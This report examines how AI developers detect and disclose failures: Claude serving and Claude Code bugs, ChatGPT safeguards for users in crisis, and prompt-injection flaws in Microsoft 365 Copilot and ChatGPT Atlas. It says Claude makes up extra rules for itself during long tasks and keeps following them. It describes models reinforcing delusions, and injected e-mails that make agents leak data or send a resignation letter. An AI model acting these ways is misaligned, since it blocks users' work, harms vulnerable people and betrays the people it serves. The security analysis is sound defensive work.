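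A more general approach is to compare the live system with a slower version that engineers trust. Anthropic isolated its third bug this way, by finding that the same small piece of code gave wrong results on TPUs and correct ones on ordinary processors. Gu and colleagues automated the comparison with a system called Ekka, which runs the same prompt through both versions and compares the numbers at each stage of the calculation. Small rounding differences are normal, so Ekka divides the suspect version's error by the trusted version's rounding error. A ratio near 1 suggests harmless rounding, while the first stage where the ratio rises and stays high probably contains the bug. On a benchmark of real silent errors, they report that Ekka identified the cause on its first attempt 80% of the time, at an average cost of about $30 per case.

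Ekka needs an engineer who already suspects a problem and can reproduce it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for checking answers that a live service has already given. If the checker draws its tokens with the same random numbers as the service, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly. A faulty service produces more mismatches, or larger ones. In the paper's experiments, the method detected a model with heavily compressed weights within 300 tokens. A similar automated check might have found Claude's sampling bug without anyone reading a conversation or knowing the right answer. However, the checker needs the model's weights, so only Anthropic or an organisation it trusts could run one on Claude.

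### What Anthropic changed

In the September postmortem, Anthropic said it had developed evaluations that could better distinguish a working version of Claude from a broken one, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also promised better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. Testing the live systems is probably the most important of these changes, because a test on a separate server never passes through the load balancer and can't detect a routing error. But when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, about 99% of the test questions will still reach the right server, so Anthropic would have to record where each one went and compare the results by server.

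Anthropic thanked users for reports that had helped it isolate the bugs, but its notices to them were less precise than the later postmortem. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), its series of status updates, described two of the bugs as resolved and said the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the other resolved bug. Users learnt only on 17 September that the routing bug had affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at its peak.

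### Claude Code in spring 2026

About six months later, Anthropic had to explain another long run of complaints, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which the company published on 23 April, again traced the problem to three separate changes. These were in the product around the model and did not affect the API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because long delays made the program seem frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results but much faster responses. Anthropic told users about the change, but many found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed it on 7 April. This was more a misjudgement of what customers wanted than a failure to detect a flaw.

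The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Anthropic meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user came back to a session after more than an hour, but the software deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude therefore had less and less record of why it had done things. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and Anthropic's own use of the product did not reveal the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions that staff tried. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

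On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to keep the text between its actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

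The detection problem was largely the same as in 2025. Anthropic began investigating in early March but couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the tool reproduced the faults. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that symptoms differed widely depending on when people used the tool and which features they used. But sample size seems to have mattered less this time. If the 3% drop means three points from a 90% success rate, 1,600 samples in each group would be enough to detect it, provided they came from the right test. Anthropic's evaluations had omitted the relevant tasks, and the deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour.

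Anthropic showed some signs of progress. It immediately ruled out the serving infrastructure, which had caused all the trouble in 2025, although it didn't describe how. It promised to have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the system prompt, and to be more gradual in releasing changes that might reduce quality. It also had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

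Many customers were unimpressed. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some felt Anthropic had spent weeks denying a real problem.

Customers can also take their own measurements. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the company MarginLab responded to the 2025 postmortem by building a public tracker of Claude Code's performance on programming tasks. Small drops are hard to detect on a small budget. According to the sample-size formula, a tracker that ran 50 tasks a day with a success rate of around 50% could reliably detect a fall from one day to the next only if it was at least about 28 points. Comparing whole weeks would lower this threshold to about 11 points, still far too high to detect a 3% drop.

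### Bugs or deliberate limits

In November 2026 some users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, especially long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, a product and communications manager at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to do this. But he acknowledged that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June, it had secretly restricted answers to some questions about language-model research, to stop people from using Claude to develop rival models. Anthropic withdrew the hidden restrictions after two days and said it would tell users when it blocked or redirected a request.

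On 9 September 2025 Anthropic told users that it never intentionally lowers quality "as a result of demand or other factors", and in April 2026 it said more broadly that it never intentionally degrades its models. The hidden restrictions came less than two months later and are hard to reconcile with those statements. A deliberate limit and an accidental fault can produce the same bad answer, so the restrictions gave users a good reason to suspect intent the next time quality fell.

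Much of the evidence for sabotage was weak, though. Some users had questioned Claude about its mistakes and treated its apologies as confessions. Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti* cites Drew Breunig, the founder of a technology company, who objected that a model will nearly always apologise after a long, disappointing session, even when it made the right choice. Logs of what the model did are better evidence, but they don't show whether Anthropic intended that behaviour.

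Arbus attributed some of the complaints to excessive caution. During a long task, Claude may make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they have stopped being useful. Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Short test questions are unlikely to reveal it because the rules build up over many turns. Anthropic was working on a correction, but Arbus gave no date for it. In the meantime, he recommended asking Claude to review its rules and drop the unnecessary ones.

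## ChatGPT and users in distress

On 26 August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards for people in crisis can weaken in long conversations, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The chatbot might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI had also found that its classifiers let through some answers they should have blocked, usually because they rated the content as less serious than it was.

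A longer conversation would carry more risk even if the safeguards stayed equally strong throughout. If each reply to a person in crisis had a 0.1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply would be about 1% over 10 replies and 39% over 500. A developer that tests only short exchanges will therefore miss most of this risk.

This flaw is much rarer than the flattery in the GPT-4o update, but it could do far more harm. It is also less likely to show up in complaints, since few people in a crisis will report a bad answer.

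### The lawsuits

In the same month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and argues that his misuse of the product caused or contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Outlook India's *From Alleged Murder Plot To Suicides* reports that seven more lawsuits followed in California in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to four suicides and to severe psychological problems in other users. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said that a court had brought several such cases together in a single California proceeding.

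Eight US states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. They accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children and other vulnerable people to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for younger users and would keep improving them. The courts have yet to test the allegations.

Lawsuits can reveal a flaw in great detail, because the families' lawyers often have the chat logs. But lawsuits don't show how often the flaw occurs, and finding that out requires measuring ordinary use.

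### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 and published its measurements later that month in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for instance by writing ideal answers or rating the model's answers. For each type of distress, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, describing the signs of a sensitive conversation and the qualities of good and bad answers.

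The table gives OpenAI's estimates of prevalence and of the reduction in undesired answers. The figures from live use compare the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Reduction in live use | Reduction found by clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
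| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% |

The percentages are small, but ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the rates hadn't changed, about 630,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, and 1.35 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The suicide figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs.

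These are counts of people who show signs of distress, regardless of how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI didn't publish the number of people who got a bad answer. The counts also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people would have had these thoughts anyway.

### Why rare cases are hard to count

Suppose a detector flags 90% of users in crisis and 1% of everyone else. If 0.1% of users are in crisis, then in a group of 100,000 it flags 90 of the 100 users in crisis and 999 of the other 99,900. Only about 8% of the 1,089 flagged users are in crisis.

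An analyst who simply counted alarms would put the prevalence at 1.09%, about eleven times too high. Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of users flagged, then dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

(1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.1%

The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate, though. If the detector flags 0.95% of healthy users but the analyst believes it flags 1%, the same calculation gives 0.044%, less than half the true figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly affect its numbers, and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods and user population change. It also says it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases. It hasn't published the detector's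 error rates with the estimates, so outsiders can't do the correction themselves.

A second check removes most of the false alarms. If a person with the same error rates reviews all 1,089 cases, and makes mistakes independently of the detector, about 81 real cases and 10 false ones remain. Almost 90% of the remaining alarms are correct, but the two stages together miss 19 of the 100 people in crisis.

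The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. An unnecessary link to a hotline is a minor annoyance, while an unnecessary message to a relative could be a serious breach of privacy. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adults choose a friend or relative for the company to notify. OpenAI uses both automated detection and trained reviewers for these notifications.

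### Studying conversations without reading them

A detector finds only what its designers thought to look for. To discover other patterns, a developer needs some way to survey ordinary conversations, but having staff read them at random would be slow and very intrusive. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which AI models do the reading and analysts see only descriptions of large groups. It works roughly like this:

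1. A model reads each conversation and writes a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. It can also record other features, such as the language.
2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, arranged so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each cluster and writes a title and description for it, such as "advice on sleeping problems".
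4. Clio discards clusters that come from too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters into broader and narrower topics for analysts to browse.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. A cluster of harmless conversations with many alarms suggests false positives, and a worrying cluster with few alarms suggests missed cases.

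Clio's privacy protections make it poorly suited to finding the rarest problems. If only a handful of people have a certain kind of dangerous conversation, the fourth step removes it. A one-line summary can also leave out the most important part of a conversation. For example, a conversation that starts with insomnia and turns into a shared delusion over several hours might be grouped under advice on sleeping problems.

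OpenAI now publishes regular statistics of a similar kind, called Signals. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* explains that an automated system classifies a sample of 1 million messages by subject each month. At the rates OpenAI estimated in October 2025, such a sample would contain about 500 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and 100 with signs of psychosis or mania. That is enough for a rough estimate if the classifier is accurate. However, Signals includes only users who have given their age as 18 or over, so it would not help researchers study teenagers, who are central to several of the lawsuits.

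Developers can also use real conversations to test a model before they release it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply and labelled the results automatically. This gives a realistic mix of requests without exposing anyone to the new model. But the earlier replies all come from the old model, so developers can't use this method to see how a whole conversation with the new model would develop. This is a serious limitation when safeguards weaken gradually over a conversation.

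None of these methods tracks what happens to a person after the conversation ends. OpenAI can count how often ChatGPT recommends a hotline, but it can't tell how many people call or whether the call helps.

### How much did the answers improve?

OpenAI defined what counted as a good answer, built the tools that found the relevant conversations, and did most of the grading. It also used the same taxonomies to train the model and to track its performance. This training should make the model better at meeting OpenAI's definition, but that helps users only to the extent that the definition is right.

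The largest improvements came from automated tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a new mental health test, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on a new test of emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates progress. For example, if two equally good models each fail a random 10% of difficult questions, then on a test made up only of questions the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%.

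Scores rose less on two older self-harm tests, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%, so the number of bad answers fell by a little under half on each. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found a similar reduction of 39 to 52%, although they used GPT-4o as the baseline. A reduction of around 40 to 50% on difficult conversations therefore has better support than the near-elimination of bad answers in the new tests. The 65 to 80% reduction in live use could still be right, because most real conversations are easier, but that estimate depends entirely on OpenAI's own detection and grading.

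The clinicians' evidence has weaknesses too. OpenAI recruited them, and some may have both written ideal answers and rated the model's. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable only 71 to 77% of the time, when random yes-or-no ratings would agree half the time. Part of this disagreement is unavoidable, since there is often more than one reasonable way to answer someone in distress. But it means that a score of 92% doesn't show that every competent clinician would judge 92% of the answers to be right.

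### Independent tests in 2026

Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, published the largest independent test on 31 August 2026. In more than 50,000 conversations, 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania talked to 77 model versions from eight developers. Automated judges graded the models on 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

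The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach other people for support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could test the older models only through the API, because the developers had removed them from their apps. Safeguards in the apps may have made those models behave differently there. But the current apps weren't generally safer than the API, apart from showing banners with crisis resources.

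This supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement. Transluce chose its own definitions and published its transcripts, but it was not completely independent of the developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access, and OpenAI and Anthropic also gave it anonymised information about real use to make its simulated users more realistic. Transluce disclosed these arrangements and published a template of the agreements.

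Most of the remaining failures occurred when users presented their situation as a practical task. Models would help with a story about suicide, or occasionally a farewell note, when other details suggested the user was in danger. "Models aren't great at detecting that," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios' *Study* (2026). The company mpathic found a similar weakness using 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), six major models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than unclear cases.

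In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. It reported that safe answers improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% when the signs were spread over several conversations. Both figures come from internal tests, and OpenAI didn't give the starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

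### OpenAI's later scores

By 2026 OpenAI was also testing its models in long conversations with simulated users who tried to draw out bad answers. It graded every reply and reported the share that followed its policies. The table compares the self-harm scores in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) with those in *GPT-5.6* (August 2026).

| Model | Score published in May | Score published in August |
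| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 92.4% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 91.3% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 90.1% |

The two older models scored much lower in August than in May, and their ranking had reversed. OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change over time, and that it may have retested later versions of a model. Comparing scores from different documents is therefore a poor way to measure progress.

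The August document reports that bad replies rose from 3.3% for the June update to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI acknowledges is a statistically significant regression. OpenAI released the model anyway because it hadn't seen an increase in undesirable answers when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results, almost the same promise it had made in May.

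The decision resembles the one OpenAI made about the GPT-4o update, but the live evidence was more relevant this time because OpenAI was looking for harmful answers rather than asking which version people liked. It is unclear whether OpenAI checked enough answers. If bad replies to users with signs of suicidal thoughts tripled from 1% to 3% in live use, OpenAI would need about 800 relevant messages in each group to detect this reliably, by the formula used for Claude's bugs with the average rate of 2%. At a prevalence of 0.05%, that means about 1.6 million messages in each group, and more if the detector is inaccurate. OpenAI has easily enough traffic for such a test, but it didn't publish the size of the one it ran.

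### Replies to critics

Until recently, most tests of how AI systems respond to mental health concerns concentrated on emergencies. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) acknowledges this gap and presents an open test that OpenAI developed with more than 80 licensed experts. Its 1,215 artificial conversations range from everyday stress to emergencies. Two specialists independently wrote grading criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. But Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* objects that the results aren't an independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose its own GPT-5.6 Sol as the grader and published the results itself. Since the test is open, other researchers can at least repeat it with a different grader.

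They should also look at results by type of case. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) found that 332 of the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier health test, were about mental health. Only 15 of these involved a suicidal crisis and three involved psychosis. A model could fail all 18 with almost no effect on its overall score.

OpenAI disputes some outside results. In October 2026 the non-profit Common Sense Media reported that ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users under 18, often alerted parents late or not at all when test accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent and a teenager link their accounts, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, Common Sense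 Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, but none had produced a timely alert. The study used just over a dozen accounts, too few to estimate how often alerts fail. But if OpenAI is right about the delay, a parent who links the accounts because of an urgent worry may still get no warning in the first few hours.

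## Hidden instructions in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 Aim Labs, a research team at the company Aim Security, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's confidential data by e-mailing one of its employees. The employee had to be using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works across Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams, but didn't have to open the message or click on anything. The team named the flaw EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the researchers believed it was the first "zero-click" vulnerability found in an AI system.

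Unlike the flattery, the server bugs and the weak crisis safeguards, EchoLeak could hurt people only if an attacker exploited it, so Microsoft and Aim Labs handled it with the procedures security specialists developed for ordinary software. These procedures were designed for flaws that belong to a particular version of a product, behave the same way each time, and can be fixed with a patch that customers install. None of these conditions quite holds for an AI service that runs on its developer's servers.

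### How an outsider can instruct an assistant

EchoLeak relied on indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI assistant reads, and the assistant follows them as if its user had given them. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a language model to score CVs, and one applicant's CV contains invisible text telling the model to approve the application, which the model may follow.

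The recruiter's request and the applicant's CV reach the model as one long piece of text. A developer can label the CV as data, which makes the attack harder but doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the CV only as data.

Copilot was a much more attractive target than a program that scores CVs, because it could read whatever the employee could read, including other people's e-mails and internal documents. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted people, and a way to send data out. He had already seen similar attacks in a dozen products. Each of these three features is useful to customers, so it is hard for a developer to remove one.

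### Five months from report to repair

Aim Labs followed coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a vulnerability reports it privately to the developer, and the details become public only after the developer fixes it. This keeps the details from attackers while the flaw is unfixed, but customers don't learn about it during that time either.

Microsoft took nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, which Adir Gruss, Aim Security's technical chief, said was on the "very high side" for such a repair. Kundu reports in *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* that Microsoft first tried to block EchoLeak's routes through the affected apps, but failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were so many possible routes. Microsoft reportedly had a fix ready by April, then delayed it when its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. It finished the patch that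 month, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. This is an advantage of hosted services over software that customers update themselves. With such software, some customers install a security patch within a day and others take months, and in the meantime attackers can study the patch to learn what it corrects.

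Microsoft said that nobody had exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. That may well be true, but customers would have had difficulty checking it, because during an attack Copilot would have been reading files that the employee was allowed to read, just as it does in normal use. Microsoft was in a much better position to look for signs of an attack.

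### Identifiers without versions

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public register in which each vulnerability has its own number, so that people know they are discussing the same one. A record normally includes a description, the product's name and the versions affected. For example, a company running version 4.1 of a program can see from the record that the flaw affects versions 4.0 to 4.2, and install version 4.3.

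The EchoLeak record, copied in the online vulnerability database GCVE, has only a dash where the version should be. Copilot customers don't choose a version and usually can't see which one is running. Even a version number might not be enough to identify the system, since Microsoft could change the model, its instructions or the filters around it separately.

Copilot's lack of numbered versions also makes a repair harder to check. When a developer patches installed software, a researcher can run the old and new versions side by side and confirm that the attack works only on the old one. Researchers can't do this with Copilot because the old version is gone once Microsoft replaces it. If a later update brought the flaw back, customers would have no version number to alert them.

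Some flaws in hosted AI never get a CVE number, so counts based on the CVE register miss them. In January 2026 Microsoft fixed Reprompt, a flaw in the consumer version of Copilot that could expose a user's chat history after a single click. iTnews' *Microsoft patches single-click Copilot data stealing attack* reports that Reprompt had no CVE number.

### Scoring an attack that works only sometimes

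Microsoft rated EchoLeak "critical", with a score of 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The score comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is supposed to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Under version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions about a vulnerability. Five concern the attack, such as whether it works over a network and whether the victim has to do something, and three concern the damage to confidentiality, data accuracy and system availability. Each answer has a fixed number, and a formula combines these numbers into the score.

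A flaw scores 7.5 if an attacker can reach it over the internet, without a login or any action by the victim, and can read all the confidential data but not change anything. The ease of attack contributes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89 points, and the damage contributes 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The system adds the two and rounds up to one decimal place. The table shows how the score changes when the analyst changes one answer.

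| Imaginary flaw that exposes all confidential data | CVSS 3.1 score |
| --- | --- |
| No click needed, and the attack works reliably | 7.5 |
| The victim has to click on something | 6.5 |
| Success depends on conditions the attacker can't control | 5.9 |
| The damage extends beyond the component with the flaw | 8.6 |

For an AI assistant, the third and fourth rows are matters of opinion. Suppose a hidden instruction works one time in ten. An analyst could choose 5.9 because its success depends on chance. But 7.5 seems more realistic, because an attacker who sends 20 such e-mails has an 88% chance that at least one will work, if the attempts are independent. It is also unclear whether an employee's mailbox is part of Copilot or a separate component, and treating it as separate adds 1.1 points. Two competent analysts who agree on the facts could therefore score the same flaw at 5.9 and 8.6.

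### The National Vulnerability Database

The US agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and standardised product names to CVE records, a process NIST calls enrichment. Many companies use scanning programs that compare the software on their computers with the database and list what needs a patch. These programs can't do much about a flaw like EchoLeak, because the fault is on Microsoft's servers.

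The database was also overloaded. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to ITPro's *NIST is overhauling the National Vulnerability Database due to skyrocketing reports*. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. The Commerce Department's inspector general found a backlog of more than 27,000 records at the end of 2025, up from about 13,000 in June 2024, according to Smith's (2026) *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*.

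In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and those in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. An AI flaw that a researcher finds before any attacker does would not meet the first criterion. A flaw in Copilot might still qualify because government offices use Copilot, but one in a small company's chatbot probably wouldn't.

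On 12 August NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* says organisations need to move from periodic patching and manual repairs to continuous, automated work. One of the seven groups of questions is about whether identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate "in an AI-driven environment", as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) puts it. That could cover the problems with EchoLeak's record, but most of the request is about using AI to find, rank and correct flaws in software generally, and less of it is about flaws in AI systems. NIST is also revising its scheme for naming vulnerable products, though the improvement it mentions is making the scheme fit hardware better, not hosted services.

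*NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026), a guide for people who wanted to reply, points out that NIST can't correct everything people dislike about the database, because the quality of the original records depends mostly on the CVE Program and the organisations that write them. So NIST couldn't fill in EchoLeak's missing version by itself, even if it had a good idea of what to put there.

The guide also warns about using AI for enrichment. Attackers can influence the text of a CVE description, so a model that reads descriptions and assigns scores could be a target for prompt injection. The model could also make less dramatic errors, such as giving the wrong range of versions, which scanning programs would then use without checking. The guide recommends that NIST publish error rates, label which entries a person has checked, and give people a way to contest mistakes.

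The request closed on 13 October. One reply, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, proposed four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system. Like the guide, it treats the database as only part of the problem.

### Closing a route and removing the weakness

A developer can stop a particular attack without removing the weakness that made it possible. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that an odd but simple prompt could make ChatGPT reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. OpenAI could block that prompt fairly easily, but the researchers argued that the prompt only exploited a vulnerability, which was the model's memorisation of its training data. Blocking the prompt would leave the memorised text in the weights, and someone else might find another way to extract it.

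EchoLeak exploited Copilot's inability to reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions in a stranger's e-mail. Stolen data left the company through image requests made by the browser showing Copilot's answers. Microsoft later closed this route by restricting the addresses from which the browser could load images, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026). The restriction didn't apply to other Microsoft services that could contact outside servers on Copilot's behalf.

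In December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak announced three more zero-click flaws, which it called ReLeak, in the same product. By then the team belonged to Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, all three attacks began with a malicious e-mail and got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. The data left through Bing in one attack, through a background service that processes saved files in another, and through Copilot's tool for running code in the third. Another company, Varonis, had found two Copilot flaws earlier in the year.

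| Flaw | Made public | Found by | What the victim had to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | Aim Labs | Use Copilot as usual |
| Reprompt (consumer version) | January 2026 | Varonis | Click a link |
| SearchLeak | June 2026 | Varonis | Click a link |
| ReLeak (three flaws) | December 2026 | Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs | Use Copilot as usual |

SearchLeak could have exposed e-mails, including those containing security codes, as well as files and calendar entries, according to Playtech's *Microsoft Copilot, transformat într-o armă de furt de date*. Varonis published the attack after Microsoft fixed the flaw. There were no reports that attackers had used Reprompt, and Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

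Microsoft seems to have become faster at repairs. Cato's team reported the ReLeak flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft patched them between 17 September and 15 November, according to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*. No repair therefore took more than 109 days. When Cato published its report, two of the three CVE numbers were still "reserved" in the public register, meaning they existed without a full record. A customer who relied on the register would have found nothing about those two flaws, weeks after Microsoft had patched them.

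Cato's researchers said Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and benefits from such warnings, but Microsoft patched all three flaws and rated one of them 8.6.

Closing routes is still worthwhile because attackers then have to find new ones, and some will give up. But the benefit depends on how hard new routes are to find, and AI is making the search easier. Cato used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts that led to ReLeak, and criminals could do the same. Copilot also keeps gaining features, any of which may open a new route.

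### Can anyone remove the weakness?

Developers have removed a similar weakness before. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. SQL injection was common around 2010 but is now rare on websites.

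David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it encourages people to expect a similar cure for prompt injection. A database has separate mechanisms for commands and data, but a language model processes both as tokens. He thinks it "very possible" that developers will never completely prevent prompt injection. He is also sceptical of filters that look for known malicious phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He advises reducing the risk, limiting the damage and, if the remaining danger is too great, not using a language model for the job.

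OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. The company still works hard to make the model more resistant. It trained another model to generate attacks, try them on a simulated copy of the agent, and use the agent's reasoning to improve the next attempt. In one demonstration, this attacker planted an e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.

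OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks that had worked and gave the new version to all Atlas users. Training can protect more than blocking a single route for data to leave, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction won't send data by any route. But the training covers only attacks like those the automated attacker found. OpenAI also didn't publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell from its account how many more attacks the agent now resists.

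### Limiting what the assistant can do

Since the model may always be open to manipulation, David C recommends putting the most important protections outside it, in ordinary software that restricts what it can do. He likes a rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level.

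Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise the morning's e-mails, and one is from a stranger. Under the rule, Copilot could not open internal documents or send anything while handling that message, because the stranger couldn't do those things either. A hidden instruction in the message might still make the summary wrong, but it could not make Copilot fetch a confidential contract and send it out.

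The rule would also prevent much useful work. If a customer e-mails to ask about a delivery, the employee may want Copilot to look up the order in an internal spreadsheet and draft an answer. That task combines a stranger's text with private data, and such tasks are a large part of the reason to buy an assistant. The software would also have to track where every piece of text came from, which is easy for an e-mail from outside but much harder for a shared document into which a colleague has pasted something from a website.

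OpenAI recommends less drastic limits to Atlas users. They can keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, give it specific tasks rather than general permission to deal with their mail, and check carefully when it asks them to confirm a purchase or a message. These measures let the agent keep its useful abilities, but they depend on users paying attention, and someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may not read the next one closely.

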